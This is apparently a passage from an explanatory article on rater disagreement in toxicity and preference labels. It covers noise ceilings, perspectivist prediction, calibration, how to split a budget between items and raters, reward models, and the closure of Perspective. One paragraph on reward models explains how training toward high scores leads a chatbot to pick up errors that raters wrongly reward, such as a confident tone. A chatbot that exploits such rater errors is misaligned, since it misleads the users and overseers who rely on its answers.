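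These limits apply to classifiers given only the text. In the invented example, a perfect predictor of the item part correlates with one person's ratings at 0.58. Adding the person's severity raises the maximum to $\sqrt{1.5/3.0} = 0.71$, and adding their personal views raises it to $\sqrt{2.3/3.0} = 0.88$, which leaves only occasion noise unpredictable.

Researchers have developed two alternatives to majority labels. One is to predict the distribution of ratings, as Wulczyn and colleagues did for personal attacks. The other, which researchers call perspectivist, is to predict each rater's answer. The Learning With Disagreements competitions give teams common data for comparing such methods. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the first edition, in 2021, had only one subjective task, judging humour in English. The second, in 2023, focused on subjective tasks, and 30 teams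 submitted predictions. The third, in 2025, had fewer participants but a broader scope.

*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, explains the third edition's scoring. Across four datasets, teams could predict the distribution of ratings, individual raters' answers, or both. For individual answers, they could use the rater's earlier ratings and sometimes demographic details.

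For yes-or-no labels, the organisers scored distributions by Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares. Predicting an 80/20 split when the raters split 60/40 gives a distance of 0.4. For numerical scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. If every rater answers 3, predicting that they will all answer 5 gives twice the distance of predicting that they will all answer 4.

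Noise limits these scores too. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic and a model predicts exactly that. Five randomly chosen raters can't split 70/30, and the average distance between their split and the prediction is 0.35. Similarly, if a rater gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a model can't predict that rater's answers with more than 85% accuracy.

These models predict some raters' answers better than others'. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, using a held-out 5% of the ratings in each dataset to compare prediction errors across raters. Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more with other raters. The squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of extra disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). The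 number of ratings a person had contributed made no clear difference.

The authors conclude that these algorithms are biased towards people with popular opinions, which would be a serious flaw in methods meant to preserve minority views. But careless raters also disagree with others more, and no algorithm could predict their mistakes. The study didn't retest raters, so we can't tell how much of the extra error came from unusual opinions and how much from carelessness. The authors also suggest that developers who want better predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. This would probably work, but partly by removing the differences that the models are supposed to predict.

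### Calibration when there is no single right label

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the comments that a toxicity classifier scores at 0.9 should be toxic. When raters disagree, a developer has to choose whether to calibrate the scores to the majority label or to the share of raters who gave each label.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, use a small artificial dataset to show that a classifier's measured calibration depends on which labels it is tested against. Raters all agree on the labels in two of the dataset's three clusters but split 70/30 in the third. The researchers adjusted a classifier with temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A higher $T$ makes the classifier less confident. Choosing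 $T$ using majority labels reduced the average calibration error from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against majority labels. Measured against individual raters' labels, the error rose from 6.3% to 9.6%, because the classifier became almost certain about items on which 30% of raters disagreed with the majority.

The same problem occurred with real ratings. On a collection of small images with about 51 labels each, majority labels gave a $T$ of 2.03 and left a calibration error of 4.3%. Using the full distribution of labels gave a $T$ of 3.18 and an error of 1.5%. On sentence pairs with 100 ratings each of whether one sentence followed from the other, using the full distribution reduced the error from 10.6% to 3.2%.

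One randomly chosen label per item worked about as well as the full distribution of labels. Across thousands of items, the random differences average out, as they do in training. A developer who keeps individual ratings can therefore correct the problem without collecting more ratings.

None of the tests involved toxicity, and two of the four collections used simulated raters. The method also treats raters' accidental errors as real disagreement. After such an adjustment, a score of 0.7 therefore predicts that 70% of raters would click "toxic" on one occasion, which isn't quite the same as 70% believing the item is toxic.

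### More items or more raters

Developers usually have a fixed budget for test labels, so they must choose between having a few people rate many items and having many people rate a few items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports Google's research on this question, and *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes that research in detail.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness, chatbot safety and job-related tweets, then simulated test data from it. In each simulation, model A's answers came from the same distribution as the human raters' answers, and model B's came from that distribution with noise added. A good test should show that A is better. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations reliably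 revealed the difference.

On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough with at least one performance measure, and the smallest sufficient number of ratings almost always included more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few. The best split between items and raters per item depended on the measure. More items generally helped when the measure was agreement with the majority, and more raters helped when it compared whole distributions of answers.

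*Forest vs Tree* covers testing but not training, and its simulated models differ from ordinary classifiers. Each simulated model gives as many answers per item as there are human raters, so adding raters also adds model answers. An ordinary classifier gives one fixed score per item, so extra raters may help less.

Different measures need different splits, and simple averages show why. Suppose researchers want a system's average rating and can afford $B$ ratings in total, with $K$ different people rating each item. The variance of the average is

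$$\frac{K\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance between items and $\sigma_E^2$ is the rest of the variance of a single rating. One rater per item is always best. In the invented example, using ten raters per item quadruples the variance, from $3/B$ to $12/B$. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real evaluations, where rankings of systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents. By contrast, a measure that compares distributions needs several ratings of each item to estimate a distribution at all.

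In practice, the same people rate many items, which *Forest vs Tree* didn't account for. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling real ratings. One of its datasets had toxicity labels from people who had each rated a batch of 20 comments. Detecting the difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the resampling ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept them. As in the studies of age and gender, treating one person's ratings as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

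The follow-up also suggests that the best split depends on the data. Accuracy was highest with one rater per item for the toxicity comments, but with 100 for D3CODE, the offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. The distributions fitted in *Forest vs Tree* probably explain why. In the toxicity data, comments range almost evenly from those that hardly anyone calls toxic to those that nearly everyone does, so a single rating gives a lot of information about a comment. In D3CODE, most comments divide people roughly two to one, so it takes many ratings to distinguish one comment from another.

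### Reward models

Reward models learn from the same kind of labels, usually choices between two chatbot answers. If the model gives the answers scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is commonly

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people made the same choice 68% of the time when asked again three days later. If ties are ignored and every choice is equally unstable, Gordon and colleagues' formula implies that people chose against their settled preferences 20% of the time. That would limit accuracy to 80%, even for a model that knew everyone's settled preferences. The estimate is rough because it comes from 75 repeats.

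The score difference also doesn't show why people disagreed. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time, A wins 80% of comparisons and the difference is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The difference is the same if nobody makes mistakes but a fifth of people firmly prefer B. Either way, a chatbot trained only to maximise the score will give everyone A, which is right in the first case but gives a fifth of users the response they like less in the second.

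Shared errors are more harmful in a reward model than in a moderation filter, because chatbot training searches for answers with high scores. Suppose again that shared error accounts for 0.4 of the item variance of 1.0, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. An answer that scores 3 points above the mean is on average only 1.8 points better in quality. The other 1.2 points come from something raters wrongly reward, such as a confident tone. Stronger training toward high scores adds more of this error to the chatbot's answers.

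The choice of raters can also determine which answers a chatbot learns to give. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the less consistent half of the raters in a simulation, about one in nine verdicts on whether a prompt was harmful changed.

### Perspective's last month

Jigsaw's Perspective classifier, which is due to close at the end of December 2026, probably has similar limits. Gordon and colleagues tested a different classifier, but their labels also came from Jigsaw. A site that removed every comment the majority considered toxic would still leave up about half of the comments that individual raters found toxic.

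A Perspective score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten people would object. Recalibrating the scores against individual ratings could make that true, but only for people similar to the raters.

Once the service closes, researchers won't be able to rescore texts to check the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found. They could train a replacement on the public Civil Comments labels and check it against old Perspective scores, but close agreement would be weak evidence of validity. In the invented example, two classifiers that learned the crowd's item scores perfectly would correlate at 1.0 with each other but only 0.77 with the construct.
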